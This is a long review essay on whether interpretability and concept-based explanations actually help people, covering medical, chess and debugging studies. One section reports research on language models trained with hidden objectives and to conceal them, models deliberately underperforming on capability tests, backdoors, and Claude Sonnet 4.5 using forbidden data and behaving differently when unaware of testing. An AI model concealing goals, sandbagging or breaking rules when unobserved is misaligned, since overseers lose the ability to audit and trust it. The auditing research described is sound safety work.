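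Players who saw concepts agreed with the model more often than players who saw only its suggested move (*p* = 0.036), and they made the right move more often (*p* = 0.042). With the accurate model, players made the right move 91% of the time with concepts and 85% without. Players who edited concepts also agreed with the model more often, but they did not make the right move significantly more often.

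These results are weaker than they look because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would double the *p* values to about 0.07 and 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The finding about editing and agreement is weaker still because Furby and colleagues counted agreement with either the model's original answer or its answer after an edit, which gave editors more chances to agree.

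In a second study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology examined ten images each and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless look-alike. The model was right about seven of the ten. When doctors edited a concept, they agreed with the model's original answer 66% of the time, compared with 82% when they didn't edit. Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped doctors match their trust to the model's real accuracy. But doctors may have edited when they already disagreed with the answer. Their accuracy was almost the same whether they edited or not (79% and 78%).

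All 12 doctors could edit concepts, so nobody knows how well they would have done alone, with only the label, or with concepts they couldn't edit. The blackjack players played without the model only in their first game, when they had the least practice. Bogani and colleagues point out that the interface also made people use a slider for concepts that can only be true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten.

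Furby and colleagues found that edits often made the concept values more accurate without making the model's answers more accurate. They suspect that the model weighs concepts differently than people do. If so, a doctor could correct the signs that matter most to dermatologists without changing the model's diagnosis.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* provides more encouraging evidence from a larger group of professionals. In this study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles. Detailed explanations specific to dermatology raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) by 2.8 percentage points compared with an AI that gave no explanation. This gain is less than half an image per doctor, but about the size of the differences in Bogani and colleagues' experiments. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like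 explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but neither is a benefit when the system is wrong.

### How many concepts people can handle

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested lists of more than six concepts on 125 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a scene, such as a bedroom, and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see in it. A program used their ticks to calculate scores for four kinds of scene, and participants guessed which one the model had chosen. Another group saw ten example pictures for each kind of scene instead of concepts.

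| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per photograph | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 28 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 12 seconds | 60.0% |

The prediction scores for the concept groups assume that people chose the scene with the highest score. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would have given the right answer, so mistakes in recognising concepts account for the whole gap between about 64% and 100%. Even with only eight concepts to look for, such as "bed" or "cushion", people missed more than a quarter of those in the photographs.

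Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit mainly on a preference question, in which 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts over ones with 4 or 64. The recognition results don't show a limit at 32, because accuracy had already fallen at 16 concepts and nobody was tested with more than 32. People predicted the model's output about as well with 8 concepts as with 32, and in much less time, so a team would do better to start with 8.

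The same researchers found that a concept's meaning can depend heavily on the pictures that define it. For each of 32 concepts, they learned one concept activation vector from each of two collections of photographs. The average similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only 0.078, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. A user who reads "chair" in an explanation cannot tell which vector it refers to.

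### Concepts that include the background

People may also understand what a concept contains and still not see it as a problem. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's judgement of whether each situation was dangerous. They explained each judgement with five other photographs that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI was using the background, which had nothing to do with the danger. Such an AI might fail at a different stretch of track.

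Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave it 60.1 when the five photographs showed the person at the same distance from the tracks as in the original, and 48.5 when the distance varied. The ratings were 55.0 when the background matched and 53.6 when it varied, not a significant difference. Five of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred matching ones. When the distance varied, participants on average gave higher ratings if the background matched. The instructions had warned them that too much similarity could mean the AI would not work well on new images.

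Müller and Klausing conclude that people may not recognise when an AI relies on irrelevant features. But they measured ratings and did not ask participants what the AI was using. Some people may have noticed the repeated background and thought it unimportant, or may have rated how relevant the pictures looked instead of judging the AI. Either way, explanations that showed evidence of a fault did not lower people's opinion of the system. The participants were not railway experts, who might have been more critical.

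### Concepts as training

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), the other earlier study that Bogani and colleagues single out, tested whether concepts could teach people to do a task without a model. People played scored games, watched an expert program play, and then played again without help. Some were also shown reasons for the program's moves, such as that a move in Connect 4 "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". The researchers measured how much each person's score improved.

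In Connect 4, with 75 players, those who saw concepts improved significantly more than those who saw no explanation, those who saw only the move, and those who saw the program's numerical estimate of the move's value. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the full list of concepts did not help. It repeated much the same reasons at every moment of a fast game. Players improved significantly only when the researchers both removed the less urgent concepts and grouped repeated actions into one instruction, such as "alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps".

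Each condition had only 15 people, and the scoring may have favoured players who were given concepts. Das and colleagues scored players with the reward function used to train the program, which in Connect 4 gave points for the same things the concepts described. A player who had learned to make three in a row would score higher even without winning more games. The results suggest that concepts can teach people which moves a scoring system rewards, and that giving people too many concepts can prevent them from learning this. The results don't show whether concepts help people make decisions when they can see a model's answer.

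Geng and colleagues tested how well 465 people could predict a model's outputs. Participants studied pictures with the model's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for new pictures without explanations. Explanations from two established methods for finding concepts automatically helped trivially or not at all. With Geng and colleagues' own method, people's accuracy averaged about 85% when the model had to tell huskies from wolves, compared with 68% without explanations. The method helped a little with otters and beavers, and not at all with two kinds of fox. The quality of the concepts evidently matters, and so does the task, since people could already predict the model's answers about otters and beavers around 90% of the time.

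### When concepts seem to help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when people find the task hard, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively use them. They base the first two conditions mainly on a comparison of their two experiments, one with emails and one with birds. The two tasks differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

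The evidence about difficulty is weak. The bird task was hardly any harder than the email task, since people with no help got 73% of birds right and 76% of emails. But they felt less sure about the birds, giving the highest possible confidence rating for only 12% of them, compared with 25% of emails. People who already feel sure would plausibly pay less attention to an explanation, but nobody has tested this by varying confidence within a single task.

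There is better support for using concepts that are easy to see. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they initially agreed on 90% of the values for birds and 74% for emails. If the people who designed the experiment often disagreed about whether an email had an "operational tone", participants were unlikely to correct the model reliably. Ramaswamy and colleagues' results also show how much accuracy people can lose by misidentifying concepts. In the bird experiment, wrong concept values appeared to make people with fixed concepts reject correct answers, though this analysis was exploratory and the effect was small.

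However, editing may also have looked more useful for birds because correct concepts helped the bird model more. With the true concept values, the bird model's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 100%, while the email model's rose only from 92.3% to about 93%. Even a person who corrected every email concept would have improved the model's answers very little. A team can do this calculation before recruiting anyone, and if perfect corrections barely help the model, there is little reason to build an editing tool.

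Active use is the least certain condition. The evidence for it comes mainly from a comparison that excludes people who could edit the concepts but didn't. Overall, people allowed to edit did no better than those given fixed concepts. Furby and colleagues also found no significant gain in accuracy from editing. Researchers could settle the question by requiring a random half of participants to confirm or correct every concept. If that half did better than those who only saw the concepts, motivation could not explain the difference.

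### What a decisive study would look like

Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays would be a good place to start, because radiologists already use the concepts. Radiologists would grade X-rays under five conditions: alone, with the model's grade, with the grade and its concepts, with concepts they had to check one by one, and with concepts taken from a different patient's X-ray. The last condition would test whether real concepts do more than make the model look well informed. The random heatmap served the same purpose for fake hotel reviews. The model would have to give the same grades in every condition that included it.

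The researchers would publish their analysis plan in advance, use two-tailed tests, and keep every radiologist in the group they were assigned to, including those who ignored the concepts. They would also report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) does this for AI support, but doesn't test concepts. When the model was right, clinicians' accuracy rose from 55% to 70% after they saw its assessment. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 39% to 30%. In 102 assessments the clinician started out right and the model was wrong, and in 24 of these the clinician switched to the model's answer. Good concepts should make such switches less common without reducing the gain from right answers.

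The main obstacle is finding enough radiologists. If their individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a three-point gain would take about 180 people per group, or 900 in all. A more practical design would have each radiologist grade different X-rays under several conditions and compare their accuracy across conditions. This needs far fewer participants, but radiologists might keep using what they learned from the concepts after the concepts are removed. To detect this, the researchers could randomize the order of the conditions and check whether radiologists did better in the label-only condition when they had already seen concepts.

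## Using explanations to find faults in a model

The radiologists in such a study would take the model as it is and judge one X-ray at a time, while a developer or an auditor has to judge the model itself. An explanation that hardly helps a radiologist might still be valuable to a developer or an auditor, because finding one fault can prevent thousands of wrong diagnoses. An explanation is useful for this purpose if people find more real faults with it, or find them sooner, than with ordinary tools such as error counts and charts of the data.

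### From suspicion to repair

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images. Researchers call such a cue spurious because it correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the disease.

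The engineer first has to suspect a fault, perhaps because a saliency map highlights a tag in the corner of an X-ray or because the model does badly at a second hospital. To test whether the tag is the cause, the engineer can paste it onto other X-rays and count how often the diagnosis changes. The engineer might then crop the tags out of the training images and retrain the model. After that, the engineer has to check that pasting a tag no longer changes the diagnosis, and that the new model is as accurate as the old one on untagged images from every hospital and patient group.

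An explanation may help with one of these steps and be useless for the others. Many experiments test only whether people become suspicious. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes ways to test the repair as well. In one, people look at explanations and suggest changes to the input features, and researchers retrain the model accordingly. They judge the explanation by how much the model improves on test data. In another, researchers mislabel some training examples, count how many of the errors people find, and measure how much the model improves once the labels are corrected.

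### Building a test with a planted fault

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model. If a developer finds three, researchers can't tell whether that is most of them or very few. They can get around this by planting a fault themselves. Adebayo and colleagues took X-rays of hands, pasted a hospital tag onto those of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to judge the age of the bones. They then checked that the network had learned the cue:

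spurious score = share of X-rays that switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added

The calculation uses only untagged X-rays that the network had placed in another age group. The researchers called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue they tried. They needed this check because a network might have ignored the tag, in which case a developer who reported no fault would have been right.

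A fair trial needs both faulty and normal models, so that researchers can count false alarms as well as missed faults. Some developers would use only ordinary tools, and others would also have the explanation. Researchers would not tell either group what the fault might be.

False alarms matter more in practice than in a trial where faulty models are more common. Suppose developers using a tool reject 80% of faulty models and 20% of normal ones. If half the models in the trial are faulty, four out of five rejections are correct. But if only 5 models in 100 are faulty in practice, the developers will reject 4 faulty models and 19 normal ones, so fewer than one in five rejections will be correct.

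### What image explanations revealed and missed

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, compared several kinds of planted fault. For one, they trained a network on pictures that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could then tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds. Saliency maps revealed this fairly well. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps from 13 of 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the background.

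The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures and compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer looking at the map would have had little reason to suspect the label.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating for a model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal model. Testers rejected a model trained on mislabelled data more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. Since all the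 testers saw maps, the study doesn't show whether the maps helped.

The 2022 study added a group without explanations and varied whether people heard about possible spurious cues beforehand. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. The table gives the median ratings. A useful explanation should lower the faulty model's rating but not the normal model's.

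| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores (calculated from concept activation vectors) rated the faulty model below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when the user doesn't already suspect the cue. This may be slightly too harsh, because among people who hadn't been warned, saliency maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. But a rating of 3 is unlikely to have kept the faulty model out of use.

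Unsuspected cues are hard to find because a saliency map can't highlight a hospital tag on an X-ray that doesn't have one, and a concept score exists only for concepts that someone thought to test. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. Concept scores also missed a third kind of cue, a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it. Saliency maps tended to highlight the tag even when the network ignored it.

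*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may detect unknown spurious cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. The score rates the explanation method, so researchers would still need a trial to find out whether a developer can see what the method has detected.

### Data scientists who trusted their charts

Professional experience doesn't solve the problem either. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built common faults into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if missing ages had been carelessly filled in. As a result, the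 model's predictions jumped at age 38.

Six participants used a readable model made of separate graphs, much like Caruana's later pneumonia model, and five used SHAP scores for a less readable one. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but participants noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four of the 11 noticed the false ages, and just one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said they didn't know the reason for the spike at 38, but decided that it "makes sense".

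Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were rightly less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the real charts. Only 18.3% of all respondents gave the model a low rating for readiness. People who used the readable model read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and the rearranged charts made them more sceptical of the model.

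This is good evidence that data scientists can trust an explanation tool without understanding it. Everyone in both studies used a tool, so the results don't show whether the tools made them worse at finding faults.

### Language models with planted secrets

These studies are at least four years old, and their models classified pictures or rows of a table. With language models, the planted fault is usually a hidden habit or objective. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers would not have wanted, and to conceal this. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. This shows that people can uncover a planted objective, but four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know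 the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the exercise as often as necessary. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests, and cheating on programming tests, and planted each one in a language model in four different ways, producing 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

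With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most useful addition was a second language model that wrote many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This raised the success rate to 58.0% and did not involve looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

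The agent struggled partly because it made poor use of the evidence from its tools. In one case, a sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint that the model cheated on tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool, meant to make the model more honest, caused the model to report faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. The scoring may even understate this problem, because it doesn't penalize the agent for nine wrong accusations if the tenth is right.

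Sparse autoencoders helped with some models. The agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with plain-text continuation.

No person took part, as in the simulated audit by Guo and colleagues, and human auditors might have followed up the hint about programming. A planted behaviour may also be easier to find inside a model than an accidental one, because training on a narrow task changes only a small part of what the model represents.

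*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, the model Gemma 3 described a short program that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, usually 2 to 9. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number it could return. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

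The researchers collected many cases like this and turned them into a prediction test. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would make a large difference to the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary sentences. All three tools had been useful in earlier tests with planted faults, but here none improved the predictions. The result was the same for agents using models from three companies, so a weak agent probably doesn't explain it. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered.

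Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent experiment on the model, because it could then have found the answer by changing the prompt and running the model again. The researchers had found the causes this way, for about $1 to $2 per behaviour, and a real developer could do the same. So the study suggests that these tools don't replace such experiments, but it is weaker evidence that they can't suggest which experiments to try.

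### Comparing interpretability with simple methods

Interpretability researchers have often left out such comparisons. Casper argued in 2023 that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools, and Orgad and colleagues still list it among the field's main problems.

The simplest alternative to explaining a model is often to inspect its training data. A bar chart of ages would have shown the excess of 38-year-olds, and a list of job categories would have shown the three names for federal employees. Anyone who looked through the training pictures would have seen that all the birds were in front of a sky. A developer who finds a fault in the data still has to check whether the model learned it. Inspecting the data works less well for language models, whose training data nobody could read in a lifetime, and for anyone who has the model without its data.

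Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a systematic comparison for two jobs that resemble locating and repairing a fault. One was to detect whether a text contains a given concept. The other was to steer a language model, which means making it include the concept in its answers. Another language model scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the researchers combined the scores:

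overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent answer full of references to baseball gets an overall score of zero if it doesn't address the question. The table shows average results for 500 concepts in each setting. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it.

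| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Asking the model in words was by far the best way to steer it. The best detection method was a very simple one that subtracts the model's average activations for texts without the concept from its average activations for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders did much worse than counting words unless the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature.

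The benchmark may have underrated sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels on their features were often shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them to the tags people put on posts in online forums, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums' topics, steering scored close to Wu and colleagues' result for LoRA, although prompting still scored higher. But Wu and colleagues tested LoRA on the original concepts, not the forum topics. Prompting scored higher on the forum topics than on the original concepts, perhaps because the topics were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and think it more useful for research than for products.

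AxBench also gave every method the name of the concept in advance, so it couldn't test whether sparse autoencoders help researchers discover things they hadn't thought of. Nanda's team found them most useful for that kind of discovery.

### Faults that do not show in behaviour

The main reply to this argument for simple methods is that testers may never see some faults. A model could have a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when its input contains a secret phrase, which testers are unlikely to guess. A model might also do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. In a 2025 auditing exercise by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only question the models and read their answers failed to identify the ones that did this.

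The best-known case involving a model that people use is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its measured misbehaviour rose when Anthropic's researchers reduced its awareness of being tested, from zero to roughly 8% according to Nanda's team. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives examples from longer, simulated tasks. In one, the model had to train a content filter and could improve its score by using private data marked "Do Not Use". It normally refused, but when the researchers suppressed an internal feature they had labelled "fake or suspicious content", it used the data and wrote that this violated the rules.

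Simple methods deserve some of the credit here. The model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, so reading its answers was enough to raise the suspicion. The work on its internals measured how much this awareness affected its behaviour, which the tests alone could not do.

The overall findings are less alarming than the example suggests. With its awareness of being tested suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved about as well as, or better than, the two earlier Claude models that Anthropic compared it with. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, with nothing suppressed, features related to test awareness only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned. The result also doesn't imply that the model was scheming, because, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

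The problem hasn't gone away. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely separate tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Tools for experts and explanations for users

A tool for finding faults can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose it gives a developer ten leads, one of them a real fault, and each lead takes a few minutes and $2 to check. By checking all ten, the developer finds a fault for $20. A loan officer given ten reasons to doubt a recommendation, nine of them false, would be worse off than with none, because the officer can't experiment on the model and has to decide within minutes.

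This only works if the expert checks the leads, which the data scientists in Kaur's study often didn't do. The leads also have to be specific enough to test. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a developer who learns that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" and still doesn't know what to fix. The engineer with the knee X-rays needs to learn that the tag changes the diagnosis. If the hospital has to use the model before anyone can repair it, a radiologist needs an even shorter message, such as a warning not to rely on the model for images with the tag.

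## Helping people learn what a model knows

A warning about hospital tags helps a radiologist only while the hospital uses that model. An explanation can also teach people something they can still use when the model is gone. Bau thinks researchers do too little of this and recommends a study in which four chess grandmasters learned from the program AlphaZero.

Teaching needs its own measure. People take a test without the model, study its explanations, and then take a new test without the model. A comparison group takes the same tests but spends the time between them on something else, such as ordinary practice:

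learning from explanations = (after − before, with explanations) − (after − before, comparison group)

Without the comparison group, researchers can't separate what the explanations taught from what people gained by practising, or from an easier second test.

People's performance while they still have the model is a poor substitute for this measure. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practise maths problems. Students who could use an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without help. Another version, which gave hints instead of answers and drew on material from teachers, raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did only about as well on the exam as students who had practised without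 AI.

### What only machines know

Those students were learning things their teachers already knew. It is harder to teach people something that no person knows. Been Kim pictures the problem as two overlapping circles, with what people know in *H* and what machines know in *M*. A list of concepts such as "striped chest" can describe only the overlap. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), which Kim co-wrote, argues that most interpretability research has stayed in the overlap and that people have more to gain from the part of *M* outside *H*.

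The usual example is a move that the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. The move, the 37th of their second game, surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo won the match. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that nobody yet understands the general idea behind the move.

Human and machine concepts overlap a lot, at least in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. But the overlap may shrink in the parts of a network that matter most for strong play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) looked for ideas such as control of the centre in another network that plays at grandmaster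 level, and detected them with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers might use ideas that people lack, or they might contain familiar ideas in a form that the researchers' method couldn't detect.

In mathematics, machines have clearly found things people had not. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. OpenAI reported this in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. So mathematicians can be sure that the theorem is true before they understand why.

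There is a gap in understanding, but closing it doesn't always require interpretability. Mathematicians can study a model's proof without looking inside the model, because the proof is text. AlphaZero outputs only moves and an estimate of who is winning, so anyone who wants to know the reasons for its moves has to find them some other way.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and judges positions, and a search program uses these judgements to explore how the game might continue. In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues wanted to find the ideas behind whole plans, so they used the search as well as the network.

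They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates chess strength, so the better one would score about 61% against the other. Ideas that separate two such strong versions are likely to be advanced.

For each position, the search gives the line of play AlphaZero chose and some worse lines it considered. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the network's activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a worse line. The researchers looked for a vector *v* that solves this problem:

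minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so the conditions require the chosen line to show it at least as strongly as the worse line at every step. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality reverses. Minimising the sum makes most of the numbers in *v* zero, which keeps the concept simple. This is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall.

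Suppose a layer had only three units, and that subtracting the worse line's activations from the chosen line's gave (3, 0, −1) after one move and (4, 1, 0) after two. A list of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working program also needs some minimum difference. If the minimum is 1, the solution is *v* = (⅓, 0, 0), so the concept depends only on the first unit. This *v* meets both conditions because ⅓ × 3 = 1 and ⅓ × 4 is more than 1.

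Unlike concept activation vectors, this method doesn't require anyone to name a concept or supply examples of it. But many of the vectors it finds represent familiar ideas, or something true of only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

The researchers first filtered the vectors by whether another network could learn the concept. They collected positions that fit a vector and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to show how much any good examples would help. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

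The second filter was whether the concept was missing from human play. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild *v* from *k* directions of each kind:

novelty = error using *k* human directions − error using *k* AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original vectors would survive both.

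Both filters are reasonable, but neither measures exactly what its name suggests. A student that studied one concept improved more on random positions than the student that had trained on random positions, so the selected positions seem to be good teaching material in general and may have taught the student more than that concept. The novelty score shows that a pattern is less typical of grandmasters' games, but a grandmaster might know the idea and rarely get the chance to use it, or think it too risky against a human opponent.

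### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues turned the surviving concepts into puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts that the other players did not see. Players first tried to find the best move in about four positions per concept, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those positions, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first or last phase and did not tell the players what the concepts were.

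In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, then brought it back to the square the player had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which exposes Black's king. Several moves later, White can therefore give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that ordinary chess principles discourage, and still have the better position. White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

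| Player | Right before study | Right after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last player a gain of 6 points, which fits 7 out of 16 instead of 15.)

All four players, who are among the best in the world, found more of AlphaZero's moves after a short period of study. Together they went from 13 right out of 52 to 24 out of 51, so they still missed just over half. The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a plan as "not natural".

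The statistics are less reliable than they look. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Across these 13 concepts, the average implies a total gain of 11 puzzles. Whole-number changes that fit this pattern and total can't have a standard error much below 0.3. The gain might still be statistically significant, but by a far smaller margin. Nearly half of the gain also came from the first player, who started at zero and so could not have got worse.

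The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group, although the student network did. After seeing a dozen strange-looking moves from AlphaZero, a player might start looking for strange-looking moves without learning the concepts behind them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for unobvious ideas all the time. That is a fair point, but it doesn't replace a control. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the tested concepts. If that group had improved just as much, the concepts would not have been responsible for the improvement.

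In this study, an answer was right only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This standard is sensible because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but a player who found a different and nearly equal move got no credit. The researchers didn't measure whether the players won more games or remembered the ideas months later.

It is also hard to say what the players learned. The researchers describe one concept roughly as manoeuvres that move pieces from one side of the board to the other, but warn that any such label oversimplifies. They admit that the idea shared by two puzzles for the same concept may not be obvious. Grandmasters may be able to learn a pattern they can't put into words, as people do with grammar, but then the test scores are the only evidence that they learned it.

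Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It is good evidence that top experts can learn from a machine's choices, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted. A trial with several hundred strong club players could include the missing comparison group, although weaker players might need more explanation than solved puzzles provide.

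### Drawing scientific knowledge from models

Scientists would like to learn from models of genes, proteins and disease in the same way, but they have no equivalent of AlphaZero to check their answers against. If a biology model contains an unfamiliar pattern, someone has to run laboratory experiments to find out whether the pattern is a fact about nature, an accident of the data or a mistake.

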